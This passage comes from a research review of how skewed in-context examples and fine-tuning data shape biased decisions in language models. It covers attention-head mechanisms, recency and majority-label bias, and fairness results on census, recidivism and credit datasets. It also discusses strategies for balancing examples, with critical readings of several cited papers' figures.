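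In the same experiments, attention did not rise in proportion to the number of matching examples. With 12 examples in two classes, six match the new case, and they received 60% to 80% of the attention of the most selective heads. With six classes, only two examples match, yet they still received about 45%. Lengthening the prompt from 12 examples to 18 also changed little. One head gave 18% of its attention to six matching examples and 19% to nine, so mostly the same share was spread over more examples. However, every prompt had equal numbers of each label, so the experiments don't show what happens when only one label becomes more common.

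Another result may help explain why a missing label does much more damage than a rare one. Qwen3-4B made little use of the examples unless some label appeared more than once. It gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, and 96% of the time with six. But it could retrieve a label that appeared only once if the other labels repeated. A single approval among seven denials can therefore still influence the answer.

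Majority label bias may not come only from attention. The researchers also describe components outside attention, in the last layers, that lean towards the most frequent label. Their prompts were balanced, so they did not directly test whether these components contribute to the bias.

### Why later examples can count for more

Yu and Ananiadou attribute recency bias to the way models represent position. A token's position affects how queries match keys, and in the attention heads they studied, this favoured later tokens. When they moved the "foo" examples from the end of the prompt to the start, attention to "foo" fell and attention to "bar" rose. When they then removed the position information from those heads, attention shifted back towards the earlier examples.

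Some difference between the two orders remained. Yu and Ananiadou think this is because the early layers have already mixed more information from nearby examples into the last token, which the later heads can't undo.

Removing the position information reduced the standard deviation of accuracy across four orders of the same examples by 23.4% for Llama and 10.6% for GPT-J. The standard deviation of attention fell much more, by 40.1% and 37.7% respectively. Making attention more even in these heads therefore removed only a modest part of the order effect, and much of the effect may arise elsewhere.

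In newer models, other heads can cancel this preference. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that read the labels give the last example roughly 1.6 to 2.3 times as much weight as the first, but *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* identified 24 heads that work against the most recent label. Disabling them made the model prefer whichever label was last. It also raised the odds of the correct label about fourfold on average, so these heads make the model less sensitive to order but also make the correct label less likely.

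The origin of this correction is unclear. The researchers expected further training on prompts with many examples to strengthen it, but after 400 steps the heads had about the same effect as after training on shorter prompts.

### Is the model only copying labels?

*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025) objects to copying accounts because a model that could only copy labels from its prompt could never give an answer missing from the examples. One of Liu's experiments supports this objection. In the task with four animals, Qwen3-8B gave "dog" an average probability of 0.82 for dog descriptions when the examples were balanced, and still gave it 0.41 when they left out "dog".

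Liu also looked inside the models when all eight examples had the label "cat". At each layer of Llama-3.2-1B, he converted the intermediate vector into a prediction as if it were the final one, a technique called the logit lens. In the middle layers, the model favoured "dog" for nearly all the dog descriptions. A few layers later, it favoured "dog" for none of them. This suggests that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it, but the evidence is correlational. Even with balanced examples, the share of dog descriptions for which the model favoured "dog" fell to 49%.

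An intervention on Pythia-1B gives firmer evidence that attention is involved. Liu replaced the attention activations in three of the model's 16 layers with those from a balanced prompt. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.05 to 0.43, almost its value with balanced examples. But disabling the heads that seemed to push hardest for "cat" did not remove the bias, so the model apparently has other ways to produce it.

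Larger models may depend less on copying. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models. Induction heads find earlier text that resembles the current text and copy what came next, while function vector heads produce a compact representation of the task. Performance with a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. An uneven set of examples might therefore affect decisions partly by changing which task the model infers, although their result doesn't show this.

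*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) makes a related distinction between two kinds of attention heads. Heads that identify the set of possible labels attend to the labels in the examples, while heads that work out the answer attend mostly to the new case. The label heads overlapped more across seven datasets than the answer heads did. Uneven labels might therefore affect the model through much the same heads in many tasks, but attention patterns alone can't establish that.

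The simple account also treats each example as a separate contribution to a total. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Gemma-2 by blocking information flow between chosen parts of the prompt. When the 2-billion-parameter version could only process each example separately and then combine the results, it kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on two others, capitalising words and naming capital cities. Restoring some links between examples brought it back to at least 90% of its full accuracy with ten examples, and the same was true of the versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

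An example's contribution can depend on the examples before it. Bakalova and colleagues didn't study prompts with a few repeated labels, so we don't yet know whether, for instance, an eighth denial has the same effect as the first.

### When one example contradicts the others

One bad example among several good ones often changes a model's answer, according to *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026). This would seldom happen if models simply added up the evidence from similar examples. The paper tested four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the models saw equations such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and had to infer whether the question mark stood for plus, minus or times. In the other, they learned the meanings of invented words. The models did well when all the examples were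 consistent, but changing a single example to follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58.

When corrupting an example turned Qwen3-4B's right answer about the sums into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted example's rule 81% of the time. Only two wrong operators were possible, so a random choice between them would have matched that rule about half the time. The minority example clearly influenced the answer, but less strongly than the 81% figure would imply without that comparison to chance.

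To find where the conflict arises, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to detect each rule from the model's internal vectors. Both the correct and the corrupted rule became detectable in the early-to-middle layers. The logit lens showed almost no preference for either rule until the late layers, where the model began to give probability to both. At the last layer of one model, the correct rule had a probability of 0.53 when the examples were consistent. With one corrupted example, that fell to 0.39, and the corrupted rule had 0.22. These measurements are correlational, and they come from prompts in which the model had to name the operator instead of doing the sum.

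A corrupted example had more influence in some positions than in others, although all the examples were equally informative. Jiao and colleagues trace this partly to attention heads, mostly in the early-to-middle layers, that attend unevenly to the examples. The output of these heads changes sharply when the example they attend to most is corrupted. Disabling five to ten of them reduced the variance between positions by 12% to 23%.

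Accuracy improved less consistently. The largest relative gain was 11%, for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but for Qwen3-4B no combination of heads gave more than 2%. Disabling random heads made every model worse, so the chosen heads contribute to the errors. The small gains suggest these heads account for only part of the problem.

### Learning a shortcut from the examples

The attention account also suggests how a model could pick up a link between group and outcome. In the earlier set of 16 loan examples, seven of the eight men but only one of the eight women got loans. Suppose each example of the applicant's own sex gets twice as much attention as each of the others. For a woman, the approvals then get a total weight of 1 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 9 and the denials get 7 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 15, so 37.5% of the attention goes to "approve". For a man, it is 62.5%. None of these interpretability studies tested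 this with descriptions of people.

*In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) provides controlled evidence that a learner can pick up such a shortcut from its context. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch. Most experiments used images represented as numbers. When the networks were trained in the usual way on a single task, they memorised it and ignored the examples. The researchers therefore shuffled the numbers representing the images into a new order for each set of examples, so that a network had to learn the task afresh each time.

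In one task, the networks decided whether a person in a photograph had blond hair. About 17% of the men and 64% of the women in the examples were blond, a base-rate gap of 0.48. Harutyunyan and colleagues measured accuracy separately for blond and non-blond men and women. With 512 examples in the context, a conventionally trained network got 26.0% right in its worst group, while a network trained on new cases in which sex and hair colour were unrelated got 68.5%.

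Conventional training rewarded using sex as a shortcut to guess hair colour, which usually helped because the new cases came from the same skewed collection as the examples. Training on ordinary text might reward similar shortcuts in language models, since patterns within a passage often continue, but these experiments can't show that.

Training against one shortcut also did not teach networks to avoid shortcuts in general. In another task, the networks had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds in the examples appeared against water. A network trained on new cases without this link largely ignored the background. But when Harutyunyan and colleagues made the background much easier to detect, the same network got every bird on its usual background right and every other bird wrong.

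## How does bias from examples compare with bias from training and fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can teach a model the same skews as in-context examples can, because both rely on labelled cases. Removing the examples from a prompt ends the skew they caused, but a skew from fine-tuning stays in the weights and can affect every later prompt, including prompts for other tasks.

### How fine-tuning picks up a skew

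During fine-tuning, the model predicts the label of a training case, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the correct label more likely. Let *p* be the model's probability of "approve", and let *y* be 1 for a case labelled "approve" and 0 for one labelled "deny". With the standard training objective, each case pushes the log-odds of "approve" in proportion to

$$y - p$$

If the model starts undecided, at *p* = 0.5, each approval pushes by +0.5 and each denial by −0.5, so fifteen approvals and one denial give a total push of +7. If training could adjust only a single constant added to the log-odds of every case, it would stop when the pushes cancel, at *p* = 15/16. The constant would then be log 15, or about 2.7. This shifts the decision boundary so that the model refuses an applicant only if the application itself favours denial by more than 15 to 1.

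Training picks up a link between group and outcome in the same way. In the earlier set of 16 loan examples, seven of the eight men and one of the eight women got loans, so the pushes on a shared constant cancel from the start. But if the model can also adjust a constant for each sex, the examples push the men's constant by +3 and the women's by −3. Training would stop when the average probability of approval is 0.875 for men and 0.125 for women.

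A real model has billions of weights and can also learn from the rest of the application. It may stop short of these values, or overshoot them by memorising the training cases.

### The same data in a prompt and in training

*Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the same 16 examples both in the prompt and as fine-tuning data for the same models. It tested GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have between 774 million and 6.7 billion parameters by the paper's count, on six text classification tasks. Its imbalance ratio is the share of the rarest label divided by the share of the most common one. In the three tasks with two labels, the ratios were 100%, 45% and 7%, or splits of 8 to 8, 11 to 5 and 15 to 1.

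The scores below are macro-F1, which gives the F1 of each label equal weight, averaged over all six tasks.

| Model | Method | Low imbalance | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Fine-tuning | 50.5 | 45.8 | 34.8 |
| | Examples in the prompt | 37.4 | 36.3 | 34.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 48.2 | 46.7 | 36.9 |
| | Examples in the prompt | 40.4 | 44.2 | 37.9 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 49.9 | 45.4 | 35.3 |
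| | Examples in the prompt | 50.6 | 52.7 | 45.9 |

Fine-tuning outperformed prompting at every level of label imbalance for GPT-2 Large, though barely at the highest, and at the first two levels for GPT-2 XL. Prompting did better at every level for GPT-J. From low to high imbalance, the fine-tuned models' scores fell by 11 to 16 points and the prompted models' scores fell by 3 to 5. Wang and colleagues concluded that label imbalance matters little to in-context learning.

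Fine-tuning failed badly on the two-label tasks, where GPT-J's score fell from 52.4 to 34.3. A model that gives the same answer to every case scores about 33 when the test labels are evenly split, because its F1 is 0.67 on one label and zero on the other. After training on 15 examples of one label and one of the other, GPT-J must have given nearly every case the same label.

With examples in the prompt, GPT-J's macro-F1 stayed between 52.5 and 53.6 on these tasks. But random guessing scores about 50, so the model had little performance to lose. The standard deviation at high imbalance was 20 points, so some prompts may have worked well while others led to one answer almost every time. Macro-F1 also doesn't show which label the model chose more often, so the score can stay steady while the decisions change a lot, as with the two equally accurate loan prompts described earlier.

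Some of the robustness may also have come from small models ignoring the labels. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by replacing correct labels with wrong ones. When all the labels were wrong, the score for GPT-2 Large fell by 8.5 points with prompting and 18.2 with fine-tuning. For GPT-J, the largest model, it fell by 17.9 and 19.4, so that model depended on the labels in its prompt almost as much as on labels in training.

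Later work suggests that fine-tuning still overrides a model's expectations more easily than examples in the prompt do. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed the answers in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, so that "no" meant that it did. Models learned this rule very poorly from examples in the prompt and much better from fine-tuning, especially when the training prompts also contained examples.

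#### A link between text length and label

Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, compared in-context examples with fine-tuning on a skew that resembles a base-rate gap. They took the shortest texts with one label and an equal number of the longest texts with the other, so the labels were balanced but length predicted the label. They put 16 such examples in a prompt or used 200 for fine-tuning. They tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B.

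Models learned the link between text length and label both from examples in the prompt and from fine-tuning. They became less accurate on texts whose length didn't match that of the examples with the same label, such as long texts from a class whose examples were short. In prompts, the effect generally appeared with about eight examples and grew as Schoch and Ji added more. Among four models from one family, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, susceptibility didn't consistently rise or fall with size.

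Both experiments gave the same models skewed data, both as examples in the prompt and as training data. However, Wang and colleagues measured only performance, and Schoch and Ji used more than ten times as many cases for fine-tuning as for prompting. Neither experiment involved groups of people, so the comparison remains indirect for data that link a protected group to an outcome.

### When a topic predicts the label

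A model can also use what a text is about as a shortcut. If most training reviews that mention food are positive, it may call a new review positive because it mentions a steak, even if the word "steak" never appeared in training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, measured this for topics in reviews of films, restaurants and shoes. For each true label, they took the accuracy on texts that mention the topic minus the accuracy on texts that don't. For tasks with two labels, their bias score is

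$$\text{Bias@C} = \Delta_{\text{positive}} - \Delta_{\text{negative}}$$

Suppose mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews from 90% to 95% and lowers it on negative reviews from 88% to 80%. The score is 5 − (−8) = 13 points, which means the model links food with praise.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, on the original training data and on a version in which every text that mentioned the topic was positive (or, for some topics, negative), then compared the results. They also prompted GPT-3.5 with eight examples. In the biased prompts, the four examples that mentioned the topic had one label and the four that didn't had the opposite label.

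Fine-tuning on biased data moved the score for food in one set of restaurant reviews from −0.7 to 14.9, while a biased prompt moved it from 0.7 to 3.2. Across all 12 topics, the average size of the change was 6.9 points with fine-tuning and 1.6 with prompting. Prompting had the smaller effect even though the prompts were more lopsided than the training data. In the prompts, the topic predicted all eight labels, whereas the training texts that didn't mention the topic still had both labels.

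This comparison doesn't prove that prompts are safer, because the two methods used different models and the training sets contained thousands of texts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few examples may not be enough to form a strong shortcut. They also found similar patterns when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, but didn't prompt that model with the same data.

Balanced prompts didn't remove the bias either. When labels were evenly split both among the examples that mentioned the topic and among those that didn't, GPT-3.5 had bias scores of 9.5 for colour and 11.6 for style in shoe reviews. Some of this may come from the model's earlier training, and some from differences in how easy the reviews are to judge.

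### GPT-3.5 on records of people

In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning on data about people. GPT-3.5 classified records from three datasets: Adult, the census data that DecodingTrust also used; COMPAS, which covers US criminal defendants; and a German credit dataset. They first gave the model no examples, then 50 drawn at random for each test case, then 50 with every label reversed. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the full training set.

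The results for Adult follow, with high income as the positive label.

| Method | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Demographic parity difference | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.898 | 0.742 | 0.399 | 0.483 |
| 50 examples | 0.899 | 0.781 | 0.257 | 0.271 |
| 50 examples, labels reversed | 0.682 | 0.614 | 0.148 | 0.037 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.915 | 0.799 | 0.190 | 0.071 |

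Without examples, GPT-3.5 identified 84% of the high-earning men and 36% of the high-earning women. Its accuracy for women was still high because few women in the dataset are high earners. Leaving sex out of the records cut the gap from 48.3 to 27.3 percentage points. The remaining gap could partly reflect fields such as "relationship", which can reveal a person's sex with values like "husband".

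Fifty ordinary examples considerably narrowed the gap between men and women, even though the examples came from data in which men earn more. Most of the improvement came from treating men worse. The share of high-earning men that the model identified fell by 14 points, to 70%, while the share of high-earning women it identified rose by 7 points, to 43%.

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap further, to 0.071, and slightly improved accuracy for both sexes. A small neural network that Liu and colleagues trained on the same data had a larger gap of 0.123. That network was right for 91.7% of women and 81.9% of men, and a random forest was about as accurate, at 91.4% and 82.2%.

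The COMPAS results allow a fuller comparison. The positive decision is a prediction that the defendant will not reoffend, and the gaps are between African-American defendants and all other defendants.

| Method | Accuracy, African-American | Accuracy, others | Demographic parity difference | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.657 | 0.663 | 0.423 | 0.334 |
| 50 examples | 0.633 | 0.642 | 0.252 | 0.214 |
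| 50 examples, labels reversed | 0.482 | 0.412 | 0.028 | 0.077 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.611 | 0.616 | 0.193 | 0.148 |
| Fine-tuning, smaller group oversampled | 0.609 | 0.625 | 0.212 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuning, larger group undersampled | 0.591 | 0.641 | 0.150 | 0.144 |
| Random forest | 0.662 | 0.671 | 0.271 | 0.199 |
| Neural network | 0.666 | 0.662 | 0.280 | 0.201 |

On COMPAS, GPT-3.5's fairness gaps with 50 examples were close to those of the random forest and the neural network. After fine-tuning they were smaller, though accuracy was about five points lower. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-3.5 remained less fair than the traditional models even after prompting or fine-tuning.

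On the German credit data, no method did much better than chance, so the results are weak evidence about fairness. Without examples, GPT-3.5 called 98% of applicants good risks, so its demographic parity difference was only 0.004. Its accuracy was 47% for women and 56% for men. With 50 examples, accuracy rose to about 61% for both, and the gap in true positive rates was 0.003. After fine-tuning, accuracy was 57% for women and 55% for men, and the gap was 0.141. The random forest and the neural network had gaps of about 0.06, with accuracy between 53% and 60%.

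#### What reversing the labels does

Liu and colleagues take the effect of reversed labels as further evidence that the bias comes from GPT-3.5's training. The result fits that explanation, but reversing the labels could shrink a gap from any source, including one the model had learned from ordinary examples.

Reversing the labels also changes several things at once. Suppose 30% of the men and 10% of the women in the examples are high earners. After the reversal, the figures are 70% and 90%, so high income becomes the more common label and women appear more likely than men to be high earners. The relationship between income and a person's job and education is also reversed. In the Adult results, the share of high-earning women that the model identified rose from 43% to 80%, but accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points for both sexes.

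The model performed worse than chance on COMPAS after the labels were reversed, so the small gaps there don't show that the method is fairer. The experiment shows that the labels affected GPT-3.5's predictions. On the German credit data, reversing the labels raised the gap in true positive rates from 0.003 to 0.170, this time in favour of women. This contradicts the paper's claim that reversing the labels reduced bias on every dataset.

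#### Resampling the training data

Changing the number of people from each group in the fine-tuning data gave mixed results. On Adult, oversampling (repeating records from the smaller group) raised GPT-3.5's gap in true positive rates from 0.071 to about 0.23. On COMPAS, oversampling made both gaps slightly larger, and undersampling (removing records from the larger group) made them slightly smaller. On the German data, oversampling lowered the gap from 0.141 to 0.088, and undersampling lowered it to 0.132.

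This isn't surprising, because randomly copying women's records barely changes the share of high earners among women, so the model can still learn from roughly the same base-rate gap.

### Does bias from training survive prompting?

Two studies by Apple researchers measured how closely a model's biases under prompting follow its original ones. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues published the first, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, in 2024. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues tested more variations in *Bias after Prompting* (2025).

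Both used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. In a sentence such as "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late", the model has to decide whom "she" refers to. Half the sentences are ambiguous like this one, and half have only one correct reading. The selection bias of an occupation *j* is the difference between how often the model chooses it in sentences with male and with female pronouns:

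$$SB_j = P(\text{chooses } j \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{chooses } j \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

If a model chooses "carpenter" in 80% of the sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female one, the selection bias is 50 percentage points. The researchers averaged the absolute values of these differences over 40 occupations to get an overall score. To measure original bias, they let the model continue the text without a formatted question. They then asked multiple-choice questions with either no examples or three.

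For Llama 3 8B and 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B, the correlation between the occupations' original and prompted gender biases was at least 0.94. Occupations that a model had linked with men generally remained linked with men. In a separate question-answering test by Sivakumar and colleagues, the lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

Further training also left the pattern in place. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found correlations of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. The overall score fell from 40.9 to 34.1 for Mistral and from 30.9 to 29.5 for Falcon. Earlier work on fine-tuning had mostly found little correlation between a model's original and later biases, but it concentrated on older models that fill in missing words and often measured the two biases in different ways.

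#### Stereotypical and anti-stereotypical examples

Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B up to 100 example sentences with their answers. The pronoun matched the usual gender of the occupation it referred to in stereotypical examples, but not in anti-stereotypical ones. A neutral set mixed both kinds with ambiguous sentences whose correct answer was "Unknown".

| Examples in the prompt | Overall selection bias | Correlation with original bias |
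|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 0.98 |
| 100 stereotypical | 30.6 | 0.97 |
| 100 neutral | 18.3 | 0.91 |
| 100 anti-stereotypical | 20.6 | 0.92 |
| 100 anti-stereotypical, with more of the most biased occupations | 15.1 | 0.91 |

The last set of examples produced about half as much bias as the stereotypical set, but the correlation barely changed. This seems contradictory only if a high correlation means that the prompt had no effect. Correlation measures whether the occupations keep their relative positions, and it ignores the size of the biases. If

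$$SB_j^{\text{prompted}} = a + c \, SB_j^{\text{original}}, \qquad c > 0$$

then the correlation is exactly 1, whatever the values of *a* and *c*. For example, suppose four occupations have original biases of 60, 20, −30 and −50, and a prompt halves them all. The average size falls from 40 to 20, and many individual answers change, but the correlation is perfect. Llama 3 70B came close to this even with no examples. The multiple-choice question alone lowered its score from 22.0 to 9.9, with a correlation of 0.94.

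So the examples can shift decisions substantially while a model's training still determines which occupations it treats as most male or most female. Similarly, in loan decisions, examples may change how much a model favours men overall without changing which kinds of applicant it favours most.

With the last set of examples in the table, Llama 3 8B's bias often reversed on sentences with only one correct reading, even for strongly male-linked occupations such as carpenter. On ambiguous sentences, the bias shrank but did not reverse. Biases on ambiguous sentences are generally much larger, so they probably influence the correlation most.

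The neutral examples may have lowered the score partly by teaching the model to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing an occupation. This would also explain why its accuracy on unambiguous sentences fell from 94.9% without examples to 83.1% with them.

In the 2024 study, with 3 to 30 examples about occupations that don't appear in WinoBias, the correlation stayed at or above 0.97 and the overall score ranged only from 22.8 to 28.7. Scores in the study's table are lower with stereotypical examples than with anti-stereotypical ones at every length, although Mackraz and colleagues write that stereotypical examples made the bias worse. The differences were at most about 2 points, so the study is weak evidence in either direction.

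Direct statements can reverse a correlation that the examples didn't reverse. When Sivakumar and colleagues added sentences that contradicted the usual stereotype for the occupations in each question, such as "most flutists are men", the correlation for Llama 3 8B became −0.47 and the overall score dropped to 9.3. With "all" in place of "most", the correlation was −0.62. The "all" version also reversed the correlation for Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B, but the correlation for Falcon 40B stayed at 0.87.

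### Overwriting an old bias

Fine-tuning data can largely cancel a bias from earlier training, at least in image recognition. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) used ResNet50, a standard image network, to detect features such as bags under the eyes in photographs of faces. It measured bias as the difference in false positive rates between women and men.

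Researchers first trained one network to recognise gender and others to recognise features such as hats, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 images for 11 new tasks. The network trained on gender was more biased than the others on only four of the 11. The difference disappeared as the number of fine-tuning images increased, at about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for eyebags. Bias from the first training was more likely to persist when the new feature was hard to see and strongly correlated with gender.

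Next, Wang and Russakovsky changed the mix of the fine-tuning images. In the test set, 20% of the people with eyebags were women. After fine-tuning on images with the same share, the network wrongly detected eyebags in men much more often than in women, a difference in rates of 0.46. They measured quality by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random face with eyebags above a random face without them.

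| Women's share of the fine-tuning images with eyebags | AUC | Difference in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A modest change removed most of the bias with a small loss in quality. Reweighting the existing images instead of collecting new ones also helped, but less. At 40%, the difference was 0.17. The least biased mix in the table matched neither the test set nor an even split.

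Wang and Russakovsky retrained every layer of the network, so they describe their results as an upper limit on what fine-tuning can achieve. When they fine-tuned on only 128 images, they had to change the mix more. The same proportions may not work for language models, which are much larger, have a different design, and are often fine-tuned by training only a small set of added weights.

### Adding a new bias

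Fine-tuning can also bias a model well beyond the task it was tuned for. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance. About 70% of the posts leaned politically right and the rest were neutral. The model's probability of giving a right-leaning answer on other topics, such as immigration and gun control, rose from 0.336 to 0.473.

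Their explanation is that an update makes the whole training text more likely, including both its financial content and its political tone. If the tone is similar across posts, its effects on the model add up, while the effects of varied financial topics spread in many directions. The model then becomes more likely to adopt that tone in general.

Their method uses this difference. They fine-tune the model once and find the strongest single direction, *uv*ᵀ, in the change to each weight matrix. They then start again from the original model and remove that direction from every gradient *g*:

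$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top \rangle \, uv^\top$$

This reduced the rise in right-leaning answers from 0.137 to 0.061. It also improved the score for financial content from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 5, still below the original model's 1.69. Some of the shift may come from Reddit's general style, because the main comparison is with the original model rather than one fine-tuned only on neutral posts.

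*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) found that models learn shortcuts more easily when trained on bare yes-or-no answers than on answers with reasoning steps. Many decision datasets, including the loan records described earlier, contain only the final label.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers with two methods that learn from judgements of which answers are better. None of the three reliably resisted spurious correlations. The two judgement-based methods could be relatively robust in mathematics, while ordinary fine-tuning held up better on tasks that depend on long or complex context.

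Examples in a prompt can offset a bias from fine-tuning. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data that linked text length to the label, then countered the resulting bias with 16 prompt examples that had the opposite link.

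## Does balancing the examples make decisions fair?

Countering a bias with the opposite skew, as Schoch and Ji did, requires knowing its direction. Balancing is simpler, because the person writing the prompt only has to count. What it could achieve depends on what they count:

- Equal labels, such as eight approvals and eight denials, should stop the model from leaning towards the more common answer. They don't restrict who gets the approvals.
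- Equal groups should give the model as much evidence about women as about men, but the prompt could still show every woman being denied.
- Equal base rates within groups remove any link between group and outcome from the examples. They don't remove a link that the model learned in training.

A set is fully balanced if it has the same number of examples for every combination of group and label. Such a set meets all three conditions.

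### Full balance against examples of women only

Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, compared fully balanced prompts with prompts that showed only women. They described each set by its group ratio (the share of examples from what they call the minority group, which was women in both datasets) and its label ratio (the share with a particular label). Most prompts had eight examples, chosen by one of three strategies:

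- **S1:** two examples for each combination of sex and label.
- **S2:** women only, half with each label.
- **S3:** women only, all with the same label.

The models predicted whether people in the Adult census data had high incomes, or whether credit card clients in Taiwan would miss payments. Each test set had 512 people, with equal numbers for each combination of sex and label, so a perfect model would show no gap between the sexes. The table below gives the demographic parity difference, with accuracy in brackets. The Claude prompts had four examples.

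| Data and model | No examples | S1, fully balanced | S2, women only, equal labels | S3, women only, one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.223 (69%) | 0.169 (73%) | 0.158 (73%) | 0.156 (72%) |
| Adult, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.231 (73%) | 0.184 (70%) | 0.156 (70%) | – |
| Adult, Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.063 (66%) | 0.109 (74%) | 0.145 (75%) | – |
| Credit, text-davinci-003 | 0.012 (54%) | 0.059 (62%) | 0.004 (60%) | 0.039 (66%) |
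| Credit, GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.039 (63%) | 0.031 (66%) | 0.023 (65%) | 0.043 (65%) |
| Credit, GPT-4-turbo | 0.297 (66%) | 0.055 (68%) | 0.047 (67%) | 0.020 (66%) |

S2 had a smaller difference than S1 in five of the six comparisons, and Hu and colleagues concluded that favouring the minority group is fairer than balance. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet, for which the balanced prompt had the smallest difference of all the prompts with examples. This was also true for equalized odds.

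Most of the differences between S1 and S2 are very small. For GPT-3.5-turbo on Adult, the improvement from 0.169 to 0.158 amounts to about three decisions in a group of 256. On the credit data, several scores are no larger than chance would produce, since a model that treated the sexes identically could still average about 0.035 on a test set of this size.

The figures for GPT-3.5-turbo on Adult are averages over five random draws of examples, and the draws varied more than the strategies did:

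| Strategy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.164–0.176 | 0.180–0.203 | 72.7–73.6% |
| S2 | 0.145–0.180 | 0.164–0.234 | 72.1–74.8% |
| S3 | 0.129–0.184 | 0.156–0.234 | 71.7–73.2% |

On both fairness measures, the whole range for S1 lies inside the ranges for S2 and S3. The standard errors in the paper hide this overlap. They equal the standard deviation divided by 5, the number of draws, when the divisor should be √5. With that corrected, S1 and S2 differ by only about 1.5 standard errors on demographic parity. (S3 is also hard to interpret, because the paper's definitions conflict on whether its examples were all high earners or all low earners.)

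Hu and colleagues' best evidence comes from a different experiment that changed only the stated sex in a set of examples. They took a women-only set with equal numbers of each label and replaced "female" with "male". GPT-3.5-turbo then predicted high incomes for 13 more men and 8 fewer women, and the demographic parity difference rose from 0.145 to 0.227. Replacing "male" with "female" in a men-only set lowered the difference from 0.203 to 0.168. The experiment used a single draw of examples, but the people in it were otherwise unchanged, so the stated sex must have caused the change.

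A women-only set with equal labels may work because it counteracts the model's existing bias towards men. Half the women in the set are high earners, which is probably a larger share than the model would otherwise predict.

### Choosing separate ratios for women and men

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, used that kind of push deliberately. The conference version appeared in October 2025, but the models date from 2023 and 2024. Their method assumes that no labelled data is available:

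1. The model predicts a label for each available record without seeing any examples. These predictions serve as the labels.
2. For each test case, the software searches for the most similar records of people of the same sex.
3. It fills the prompt with such records, so that a chosen share of them has the positive label.

The researchers set this share separately for women's prompts and men's prompts. Each share could take six values (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0), which gave 36 pairs. They tested these pairs on the Adult and German credit datasets and on two tasks that used census survey data from New York to predict income and public health insurance.

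Raising the share of positive examples for one sex raised that sex's selection rate on every dataset and model. For Llama 3 8B on Adult, a high enough share of positive examples for women pushed their selection rate above men's. Randomly chosen examples with similar label ratios had no clear effect. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' finding that past decisions matter much more when the past cases resemble the new one.

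Cherepanova and colleagues then looked for the most accurate pair among those that brought the selection rates close together. They measured fairness with two ratios, both equal to 1 when groups are treated equally. The selection-rate ratio divides the lower group's rate by the higher group's, and the equalized odds ratio compares true positive rates and false positive rates between groups. Each cell gives the value without examples, then with the chosen pair.

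| Task | Model | Accuracy | Selection-rate ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Mistral 7B | 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.36 → 0.93 | 0.43 → 0.68 |
| Adult | Mixtral 8x7B | 0.79 → 0.76 | 0.51 → 0.91 | 0.57 → 0.81 |
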